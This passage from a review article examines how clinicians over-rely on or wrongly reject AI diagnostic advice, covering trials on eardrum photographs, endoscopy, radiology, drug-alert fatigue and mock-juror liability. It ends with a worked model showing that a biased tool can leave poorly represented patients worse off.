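| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the gaps between the averages because they come from a statistical model. The averages also understate the effect of the flawed advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its reasoning score on the three flawed ones would have been about 62%.

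The 23-point gap may reflect both the harm of misleading advice and the loss of helpful advice, because the comparison group received correct AI recommendations. A physician who recognized every planted error and relied on their own knowledge could still score lower than a colleague with sound advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from physicians being misled.

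We don't know what these physicians would have scored alone, and other trials suggest very different baselines. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same research team, Pakistani physicians averaged 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% with an LLM. If 42.6% is the right baseline, physicians with flawed advice still did much better than they would have alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar trial with 50 American physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The median score was 74% without the LLM and 76% with it. If the baseline is closer to 74%, the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have with no advice.

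The earlier Pakistani trial is probably the closer match, because its participants had similar training and worked in the same country. But its cases may have been harder, since even its physicians with an LLM scored 13.5 points below the 2025 group with unaltered advice. Raising its baseline by the same amount gives about 56%, not far below 62%. On these rough figures, losing good help could account for much or all of the drop.

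Some physicians were probably misled, since this happens often in other experiments. Counting the wrong answers that repeated a planted error would help show how many. The trial establishes that the quality of the advice made a large difference to physicians, even though they were free to ignore it and had practised evaluating it. It can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group.

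### Physicians who did not learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians who keep using a faulty tool notice that its advice doesn't match what happens to patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

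In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled "high sensitivity" | Patients labelled "low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
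|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| **Drug that did nothing** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own treatment choices help explain why they kept believing the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the "low" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the "high" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the "low" ones. The labels would then look correct, although the extra recoveries came entirely from the extra doses. To find the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups.

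In a real clinic, a physician who withheld a working drug from a third more of the "low" patients would see about 17 fewer recoveries for every 100 of them. The outcome data would then appear to justify the decision.

The second experiment is more troubling because the evidence against the drug was easier to see. The average physician left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered without the drug. Even so, physicians in both groups rated the useless drug moderately effective.

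The experiments had no group without labels and no group whose labels came from a person, so they do not show that the labels were persuasive because they came from AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among internet users in an earlier version that did not describe the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how they used the drug. The task was also artificial, with no symptoms, medical history or test results to consider. Physicians who had never heard of the disease may have thought it reasonable to trust a classification that somebody had presumably checked.

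Still, the physicians had better feedback than most clinicians get. They learned the result of every decision immediately, whereas a clinician may never learn what happened to a patient who recovers or dies at home. The experiments suggest that health systems should not count on clinicians to discover a tool's systematic errors just by using it.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that experience helps radiologists resist over-reliance but is not enough to prevent it. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

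Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison shares the Pakistani trial's weakness of comparing wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The cases with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. The difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers is more informative, since both groups read the same images with the same suggestions.

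In a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or an acute infection. Participants first did this without AI. They then classified the same photographs in a new order with invented AI advice, which was right for 18 and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

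| Experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced physicians were still the most accurate group when the advice was wrong. They also lost the most points, but they had started with more right answers. Relative to their starting accuracy, they lost less than the students and about as much as physicians with six to ten years of experience. The differences between groups are uncertain because only 34 participants had 11 or more years of experience and the whole comparison rests on three photographs.

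Hedman and colleagues also published counts of every type of decision, so the two reliance ratios described earlier can be calculated. When participants started wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 784 of 1,530 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.51. When they started right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 148 of 322 cases, a relative self-reliance of 0.46. They were about as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one as from a wrong answer to a right one, which suggests they could barely tell good advice from bad when they disagreed with it.

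Participants also abandoned 9% of the right answers that the AI supported, so some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the tool.

A small American study found a much larger difference. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to assess real children's records for autism, with software help on half of the cases. When the software was wrong, trainees got 0% of cases right, while clinicians who had finished their training got 66.67%. Judging by the published percentages, though, trainees made only four such decisions and trained clinicians six. The result is consistent with the other studies but is weak evidence on its own.

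In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also cites studies in which experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. Experience probably gives some protection, both because experts know more and because they may give up right answers less readily. If so, the least experienced clinicians, who have the most to gain from a tool, are also the most vulnerable to its mistakes.

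Clinicians' confidence is a poor warning that a tool has misled them. In the Swedish study, participants' confidence on the three misleading photographs averaged 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the wrong advice, although they had become much less accurate.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

Rushed clinicians have less time to check a tool's output, but the evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images in their experiment. Harmful switches did not become more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts relied more on the AI. *What's the Difference?* describes an earlier pathology experiment in which time pressure weakened false confirmation. Outside medicine, people relied on automation more under time pressure in some studies and less in others.

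These findings may be compatible. A hurried person might accept more of what the tool suggests, which would make large errors more damaging, but spend less time looking for support for their own first impression. This explanation is speculative. A time limit on a single image is also very different from the end of a long shift, when a clinician is tired and the waiting room is full.

### Do the effects shrink in realistic conditions?

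Nearly all of these experiments used invented advice or selected cases, and none of the participants could hurt a patient. Errors were also unusually common, appearing in 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. Experts may well be more careful in their real jobs, where they can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give this objection some support. They found that many studies detect automation bias while others find little or none, even among studies of experts using similar kinds of tools. They suspect that the results conflict partly because researchers use tasks without a realistic context and rarely test the people who would use the tool. For LLMs, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic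 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from live consultations.

Breast screening provides better evidence for the objection. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. If relying on the AI had made them miss many others, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign of this.

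The result is reassuring about that tool in that programme. But it measures the net effect of a good tool, and some radiologists may still have made mistakes by following the AI, even though its benefits outweighed them. This kind of trial does not show what the same radiologists would do with a tool that was wrong more often.

Much of the apparent disagreement about the size of the effect may also come from researchers using different denominators. In the Swedish ear study, participants made 174 harmful switches. That is 54% of the 322 cases in which they started right and the AI was wrong, but only 3% of all 5,439 decisions. The first figure measures how susceptible participants were to the AI's errors, and the second measures how often this led to a harmful switch with a tool that was right 86% of the time. The second figure could easily be lower in practice, even if the first stayed the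 same, because most tools in use make fewer errors than the ones in experiments.

Over-reliance does more harm when the tool is wrong more often. Per 1,000 decisions, the ear study had 144 beneficial switches and 32 harmful ones. If the AI had been wrong twice as often and participants had behaved the same way, they would have made about 120 beneficial switches and 64 harmful ones. At an error rate of about 43%, the two would have been equal. People might grow more suspicious of a tool that bad, although the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments did not, even when using worthless labels.

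Other features of real practice could make over-reliance worse than it was in the experiments. Participants who see a wrong answer every few minutes have many chances to become wary, while a clinician whose tool is wrong once a week has few. Many clinics also lack some of the safeguards that were missing from the experiments. The Swedish participants had 30 seconds with a photograph, a one-line history and no way to test how the eardrum moved. Those limits are artificial for a physician in Sweden but closer to normal in a poorly equipped clinic.

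## Why do clinicians reject advice that is right?

Clinicians sometimes keep a wrong answer even after a tool shows them the right one. In the Swedish ear study, when participants started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they kept a wrong answer about half the time. Some clinicians distrust the tool, occasionally for good reasons. Others reject its advice out of habit, confidence in their own judgement, or worry about what colleagues or a court would think. These motives are hard to tell apart afterwards because the patient's record usually shows only what the clinician decided.

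### Endoscopists who kept their own answers

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer, and the early growths are hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for these growths in videos, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas, and pathologists had confirmed the right answers. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, one with the AI and one without.

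| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Endoscopist right without AI** | 629 stayed right, 11 became wrong | 50 stayed right, 20 became wrong |
| **Endoscopist wrong without AI** | 86 became right, 154 stayed wrong | 5 became right, 79 stayed wrong |

In 165 decisions, or nearly 16%, the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI had the right one. Most of these were initial errors that the endoscopist could have corrected by following the AI. When endoscopists started wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 86 of 240 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.36. When they started right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 50 of 70 cases, a relative self-reliance of 0.71. The Swedish participants scored 0.51 for AI reliance and 0.46 for self-reliance, so the endoscopists were much more inclined to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong.

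The AI raised the endoscopists' accuracy from 69% to 74%, but it was right 85% of the time on its own. Roser and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists would have got about 16% more cases right if they had trusted the AI blindly. The gain would have been about 11 points, because they would also have got wrong the 55 cases in which they correctly rejected its advice.

The endoscopists did not seem to think badly of the tool. The 16 who answered a survey rated its trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 for harmless tissue and 3.4 for growths. In interviews, they often could not explain why they had disregarded it, beyond saying that it "did not feel right". A flickering highlight may have been less convincing, since the AI's highlight had stayed steady on the screen in 82% of the successful corrections. But steady highlights may also have marked the more obvious growths.

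### How much weight do radiologists give an AI?

In the Barrett's study, endoscopists could only agree or disagree with the AI. An experiment led by economists at MIT instead measured how far an AI's prediction moved radiologists' own estimates. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reported results from 180 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) expanded the experiment to 227 radiologists and again found no average improvement. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants in the expanded experiment.

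The radiologists read old chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each abnormality. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five senior chest radiologists provided the reference answers. The participants did not ignore the AI, since seeing its predictions closed about 18% of the gap between their estimates and its own. To find out whether this was enough, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that can be written as:

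final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined this evidence perfectly with their own reading would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88.

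Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is 16 times more likely if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. If the radiologist gave both full weight, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only about 38%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Ignorance of the tool's quality cannot fully explain it, because the researchers had shown participants a study in which the AI matched or beat radiologists.

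The 80% figure is correct only if the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist. Both have looked at the same X-ray, so some of what the AI detects is already in the radiologist's estimate. The radiologists seemed to count this shared evidence twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

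This second mistake matters because, in the model, radiologists who only underweight the AI's advice still gain something from it, since they move in the right direction but not far enough. With both mistakes, the AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight overall but were still misled by it in some cases. If a hospital simply urged them to trust the AI more, they could be misled more often.

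The reference answers were senior radiologists' opinions, not confirmed diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in another experiment, where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Most clinicians encounter decision support as pop-up alerts in an electronic record, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare, and many alerts are not very accurate. When too many alerts turn out not to matter, clinicians become less attentive to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

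Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. A doctor there who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 92% of the time and saved a lot of effort. Each dismissal would have been reasonable, but dismissing every alert would have made the system useless. The hospital withdrew the system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts.

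According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit, including correct ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this as a shift from analysing each alert to responding by rule of thumb. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and collected data at a single point in time, so busier wards or sicker patients could explain some of the difference. Staff may also switch the alarms off, as some did in the hospital studies reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*.

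*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. A high override rate therefore does not prove that clinicians have stopped thinking. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and the published counts imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest. The clinicians were clearly reading the alerts, or at least the charts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again, which is sensible but not always safe.

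### Right advice at the wrong moment

Clinicians may also reject advice they agree with because they cannot act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of them, or about 60%. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were postponing a decision rather than disagreeing with the advice, although some may never have taken those steps. In written comments, other clinicians explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for treatment.

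Clinicians can also reject correct advice because it comes at the wrong time. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing a reminder to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for something else. Clinicians who regularly receive correct advice when they can't use it could plausibly stop reading it and miss advice they could have used.

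### When bad experiences spread to good advice

Participants in research by Dietvorst and colleagues lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. A clinician can also lose faith in a tool without being irrational, because the cases they remember may not represent how well it usually performs.

Suppose a clinician working alone diagnoses 75% of patients correctly. A tool is right for 92% of patients without rashes but only 40% of those with rashes, who make up a tenth of all patients. The clinician finds rashes difficult and consults the tool mainly for them.

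| What the clinician does | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 750 |
| Always follows the tool | 868 |
| Ignores the tool for rashes and follows it otherwise | 903 |

Everything this clinician has seen suggests that the tool is worse than they are, so it is reasonable for them to abandon it. But their patients then get 153 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 than if the clinician ignored the tool only where it is weak. Once the clinician stops using the tool, they also never see the evidence that could change their mind.

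Clinicians can also overestimate a tool's error rate because, without a confirmatory test, every disagreement can look like the tool's mistake. In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists' unaided answers differed from the AI's in 310 decisions, and the AI was right in 240 of them. Endoscopists who assumed their own readings were correct would have counted all 310 as AI errors and missed the 84 errors they shared with the AI. The AI would have seemed wrong 30% of the time, when its real error rate was 15%. Biopsy results would correct this impression in hospitals that do biopsies and report the results to the endoscopist.

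How trust recovers is less clear. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software to flag blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. The software moved flagged scans to the top of their queue with an orange alert, so even sceptics kept seeing its results. Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

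Even after five years of use in the hospital system, some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who rarely moved their cursor over the AI's alerts agreed with 81% of its flags, as did those who did so most often, compared with 91% for those in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked at the alerts this way were bypassing the AI, while those who did so most often were examining its claims closely. If so, neglect and careful review can lead to the same rejection rate. The data do not show who was right about each scan, so the number of unjustified rejections is unknown.

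### Confidence and experience

Overconfidence may be one reason clinicians reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained. This makes sense because people who are wrongly sure of an answer see no reason to look for a better one.

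The evidence is contradictory on whether more experienced clinicians are more likely to reject correct advice. In the Barrett's study, experts accepted the AI's correction in 16 of 57 cases (28%), and the other endoscopists in 70 of 183 (38%), but only four participants were experts. Hedman and colleagues found the opposite among Swedish primary care physicians. For every 100 times they accepted the AI's correction, medical students kept a wrong answer about 110 times, while physicians with 11 or more years of experience did so about 68 times.

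*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often each group of clinicians was right to reject the AI's diagnosis, which helps distinguish stubbornness from good judgement. Clinicians disagreed with the AI's diagnosis in 499 cases and rejected it in 104.

| | Rejected the AI when they disagreed with it | Were right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 of 76 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
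| Senior residents | 30 of 187 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 48 of 236 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as the senior residents but were no better at choosing when to reject it. The numbers are small, but all three groups were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI, which was very accurate in these disagreements. Experience had made the professors more willing to stand by their first answer, which would have been more useful with a less accurate AI.

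### Do clinicians reject advice because they cannot see the reasons?

Clinicians often complain that AI tools are opaque. *Use of mHealth Apps by General and Family Medicine Physicians in Portugal* reports that 77 of 141 family doctors were concerned about the reliability of AI and the risk of error, and links this concern partly to "black box" models. It seems reasonable for a doctor to hesitate to act on a probability given without an explanation when it contradicts what they can see.

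The experiments give only weak support to the idea that opacity makes clinicians reject right advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, explanations made lay people follow an AI more, whether or not it was right. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the relevant part of an image did not make radiologists more accurate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different ways of presenting an LLM's answer. When the LLM gave a list of possible diagnoses, physicians followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the standard format. Presentation can clearly change how much clinicians defer to a tool, but these figures cover only wrong advice, so they don't show why clinicians reject right advice.

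### What colleagues think

A clinician may accept that a tool is useful and still not want to be seen using it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins health system to read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the physician used generative AI | Average rating of clinical skill |
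|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To check their own decision | 4.99 |
| As the main aid to the decision | 3.79 |

The same clinicians who rated the physician lower for using generative AI also rated it as somewhat useful for accurate assessment. A junior clinician who depends on seniors for references or referrals might sensibly avoid using it, even though this does not benefit the patient.

The experiment does not show that the penalty is specific to AI. Yang and colleagues note that people who seek advice of any kind can appear less competent, and the physician in the comparison group had no help. Including a physician who phoned a colleague would have helped test this. The survey dates from August and September 2024, and attitudes may have softened as AI use has spread.

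### Does the law punish clinicians for following AI?

Experiments mostly suggest that malpractice law gives doctors a reason to follow AI, although legal scholars have worried that it would discourage them from doing so. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Telling participants about the AI's error rates softened these judgements. When both had missed the bleed, for example, learning how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut support for the patient from a half to a third.

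The same research group then tested whether reading the scan twice would protect the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, among 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. When the radiologist had read it both before and after, 53% did. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that this pushes radiologists towards agreeing with the AI, since a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

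In both of those tests the AI's finding was correct. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and unusual treatment advice. American adults, German adults and German physicians judged a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after a chemotherapy decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought rejecting the advice was less reasonable than accepting it. German physicians, who resemble the court experts in German malpractice cases, rated rejecting it 5.31 out of 7 on average and accepting it 6.03. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice did not differ significantly.

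Blame after the event therefore seems more likely to cause over-reliance than distrust. It could still discourage clinicians from using a tool. Judging by the Brown figures, a radiologist who misses a bleed is in a weaker legal position if an AI recorded the right answer than if no AI was used. Clinicians may also be more afraid than these results justify, because the law is unsettled. Sánchez notes that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. He cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

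Fear of lawsuits did not explain the MIT results. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether liability had made radiologists unwilling to rule anything out. If it had, the AI could only have raised their estimates. But the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

### Distrust of algorithms or of advice in general?

People discount advice from humans as well as from AI, as *Algorithm, expert, or both* points out. Researchers, including Roser and colleagues, often call the rejection of good AI advice "algorithm aversion", which implies that clinicians would have accepted the same advice from a person. The Barrett's study and the MIT experiment cannot show that clinicians resisted the advice because it came from AI, since neither included a human adviser.

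To separate the two, researchers need to give people identical advice under different labels. The chest X-ray experiment in *Do as AI say* labelled advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, and the drop was about half as large as the drop for wrong advice. The 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians rated the two labels about the same. The label did not significantly change how many diagnoses either group got right.

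van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found something similar among lay people checking X-rays for broken bones. In the first experiment, 46 participants agreed with "AI" advice as often as with "human" advice but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond. The researchers' model of the decision process attributed the delay to extra caution, not to a belief that the AI was less reliable. The hesitation was still there in a second experiment, in which the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists.

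Other medical studies do find a preference for humans. In one cited by van Maanen and colleagues, people preferred a human radiologist to an algorithm for reading MRI scans, although they knew the algorithm was more accurate. But they were choosing an adviser, which is different from responding to advice already on the screen. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also choosing, in their case between their own forecasts and a model's.

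Current evidence suggests that aversion to algorithms affects what clinicians say about a tool and perhaps whether they open it. Once they have read the advice, they seem to treat it much as they would a colleague's, and often give it too little weight. If so, the endoscopists in the Barrett's study would probably have left most of the 154 errors uncorrected even if a human expert had made the highlights.

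## When does a biased tool leave some patients worse off than no tool?

Clinicians often follow some of a tool's wrong advice and reject some of its correct advice. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often each mistake happens, which can differ between groups of patients. A tool can therefore raise a clinic's average accuracy while leaving some patients worse off than they would be without it.

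### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a clinician makes a diagnosis, sees the tool's suggestion, and either keeps the first answer or switches. Beneficial switches raise accuracy and harmful ones lower it. Five quantities determine how often each kind happens:

- c is the clinician's accuracy without the tool.
- q is the chance that the tool is right when the clinician is wrong.
- r is the chance that the tool is wrong when the clinician is right.
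- a is relative AI reliance, or how often the clinician accepts right advice after a wrong first answer.
- b is 1 minus relative self-reliance, or how often the clinician accepts wrong advice after a right first answer.

Beneficial switches happen for a share (1 − c) × q × a of all patients, and harmful switches for a share c × r × b. So

change in accuracy = (1 − c) × q × a − c × r × b.

A hypothetical clinic has two groups of patients, and the clinician alone is right 75% of the time for both. For the group that resembles the patients in the tool's training data, q is 0.7 and r is 0.1. For the other group, which was scarce in that data, q is 0.4 and r is 0.3. The clinician cannot tell which advice to believe and accepts 60% of the advice that contradicts their first answer, so a and b are both 0.6.

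| Per 1,000 patients in each group | Well represented | Poorly represented |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician starts wrong | 250 | 250 |
| Of these, the tool is right | 175 | 100 |
| Of these, the clinician switches (gain) | 105 | 60 |
| Clinician starts right | 750 | 750 |
| Of these, the tool is wrong | 75 | 225 |
| Of these, the clinician switches (loss) | 45 | 135 |
| **Net change in correct diagnoses** | **+60** | **−75** |

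Accuracy rises by 6.0 points for the well-represented patients and falls by 7.5 points for the poorly represented ones. If the poorly represented patients make up a tenth of the clinic's patients, overall accuracy still rises by about 4.7 points, and the tool would look beneficial in a trial that reported only the overall result. The overall gain would disappear only if they made up 44% of patients.

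The figures are invented, but real tools differ in this way. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin than on darker. Accuracy also fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photographs.

When a and b are equal, the formula has a simpler form:

change in accuracy = a × (tool's accuracy − clinician's accuracy).

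In the example, the tool alone is right for 85% of the well-represented patients and 62.5% of the others, against 75% for the clinician. A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad should therefore follow the tool's advice only for patients on whom the tool is more accurate than the clinician. The tool's overall accuracy, nearly 83% in this clinic, does not show that it is less accurate than the clinician for some patients.

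### More trust, less trust and better judgement

A hospital that discovers the problem might warn its staff to be more sceptical. Suppose clinicians then accept only 20% of the advice that contradicts them. Or suppose they somehow learn to recognise most of the bad advice, so that they still accept 60% of contradicting advice when it is right but only 10% when it is wrong.

| Clinician | a | b | Well represented | Poorly represented |
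|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.6 | 0.6 | +6.0 points | −7.5 points |
| Wary | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2.0 points | −2.5 points |
| Discerning | 0.6 | 0.1 | +9.75 points | +3.75 points |

General wariness cuts both the harm and the benefit by two-thirds, so the poorly represented patients would still do better without the tool. Changing the level of trust scales harm and benefit together, and these patients gain from the tool only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more general model that also treats how often people follow advice and how well they distinguish between cases as separate sources of loss.

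Data from the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues show this scaling. The LLM's explanations increased by roughly half both what lay people gained from its right answers and what they lost from its wrong ones. The AI was usually right, so the explanations raised the average benefit. But if the AI had been right only half the time for some group of patients, and people had responded to it the same way, they would have lost 3.0 points without the explanations and about 3.9 with them.

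How discerning do clinicians have to be? Rearranging the formula shows that a group gains only if

a ÷ b > (c × r) ÷ [(1 − c) × q].

For the poorly represented patients in the example, the right-hand side is 2.25, so they would benefit only if clinicians accepted right corrections more than 2.25 times as readily as wrong ones. For the well-represented patients, the figure is only 0.43, so even clinicians who accepted wrong corrections more readily than right ones might do them no harm.

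*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven studies in which clinicians answered first and then saw advice from a real or simulated AI. These counts and those from the Swedish ear study and the Barrett's study give nine real pairs of a and b. The last column applies each pair to the invented group of poorly represented patients.

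| Task | a | b | a ÷ b | Change for poorly represented patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum photographs | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.9 | −7.0 points |
| Barrett's oesophagus videos | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.3 | −2.8 points |
| Ulcerative colitis videos | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1.5 | −1.6 points |
| Knee MRI scans | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.7 | −0.5 points |
| Colorectal lesion videos | 0.77 | 0.36 | 2.1 | −0.5 points |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.34 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 0.0 points |
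| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.4 | +0.2 points |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.8 | +0.9 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.1 | +5.8 points |

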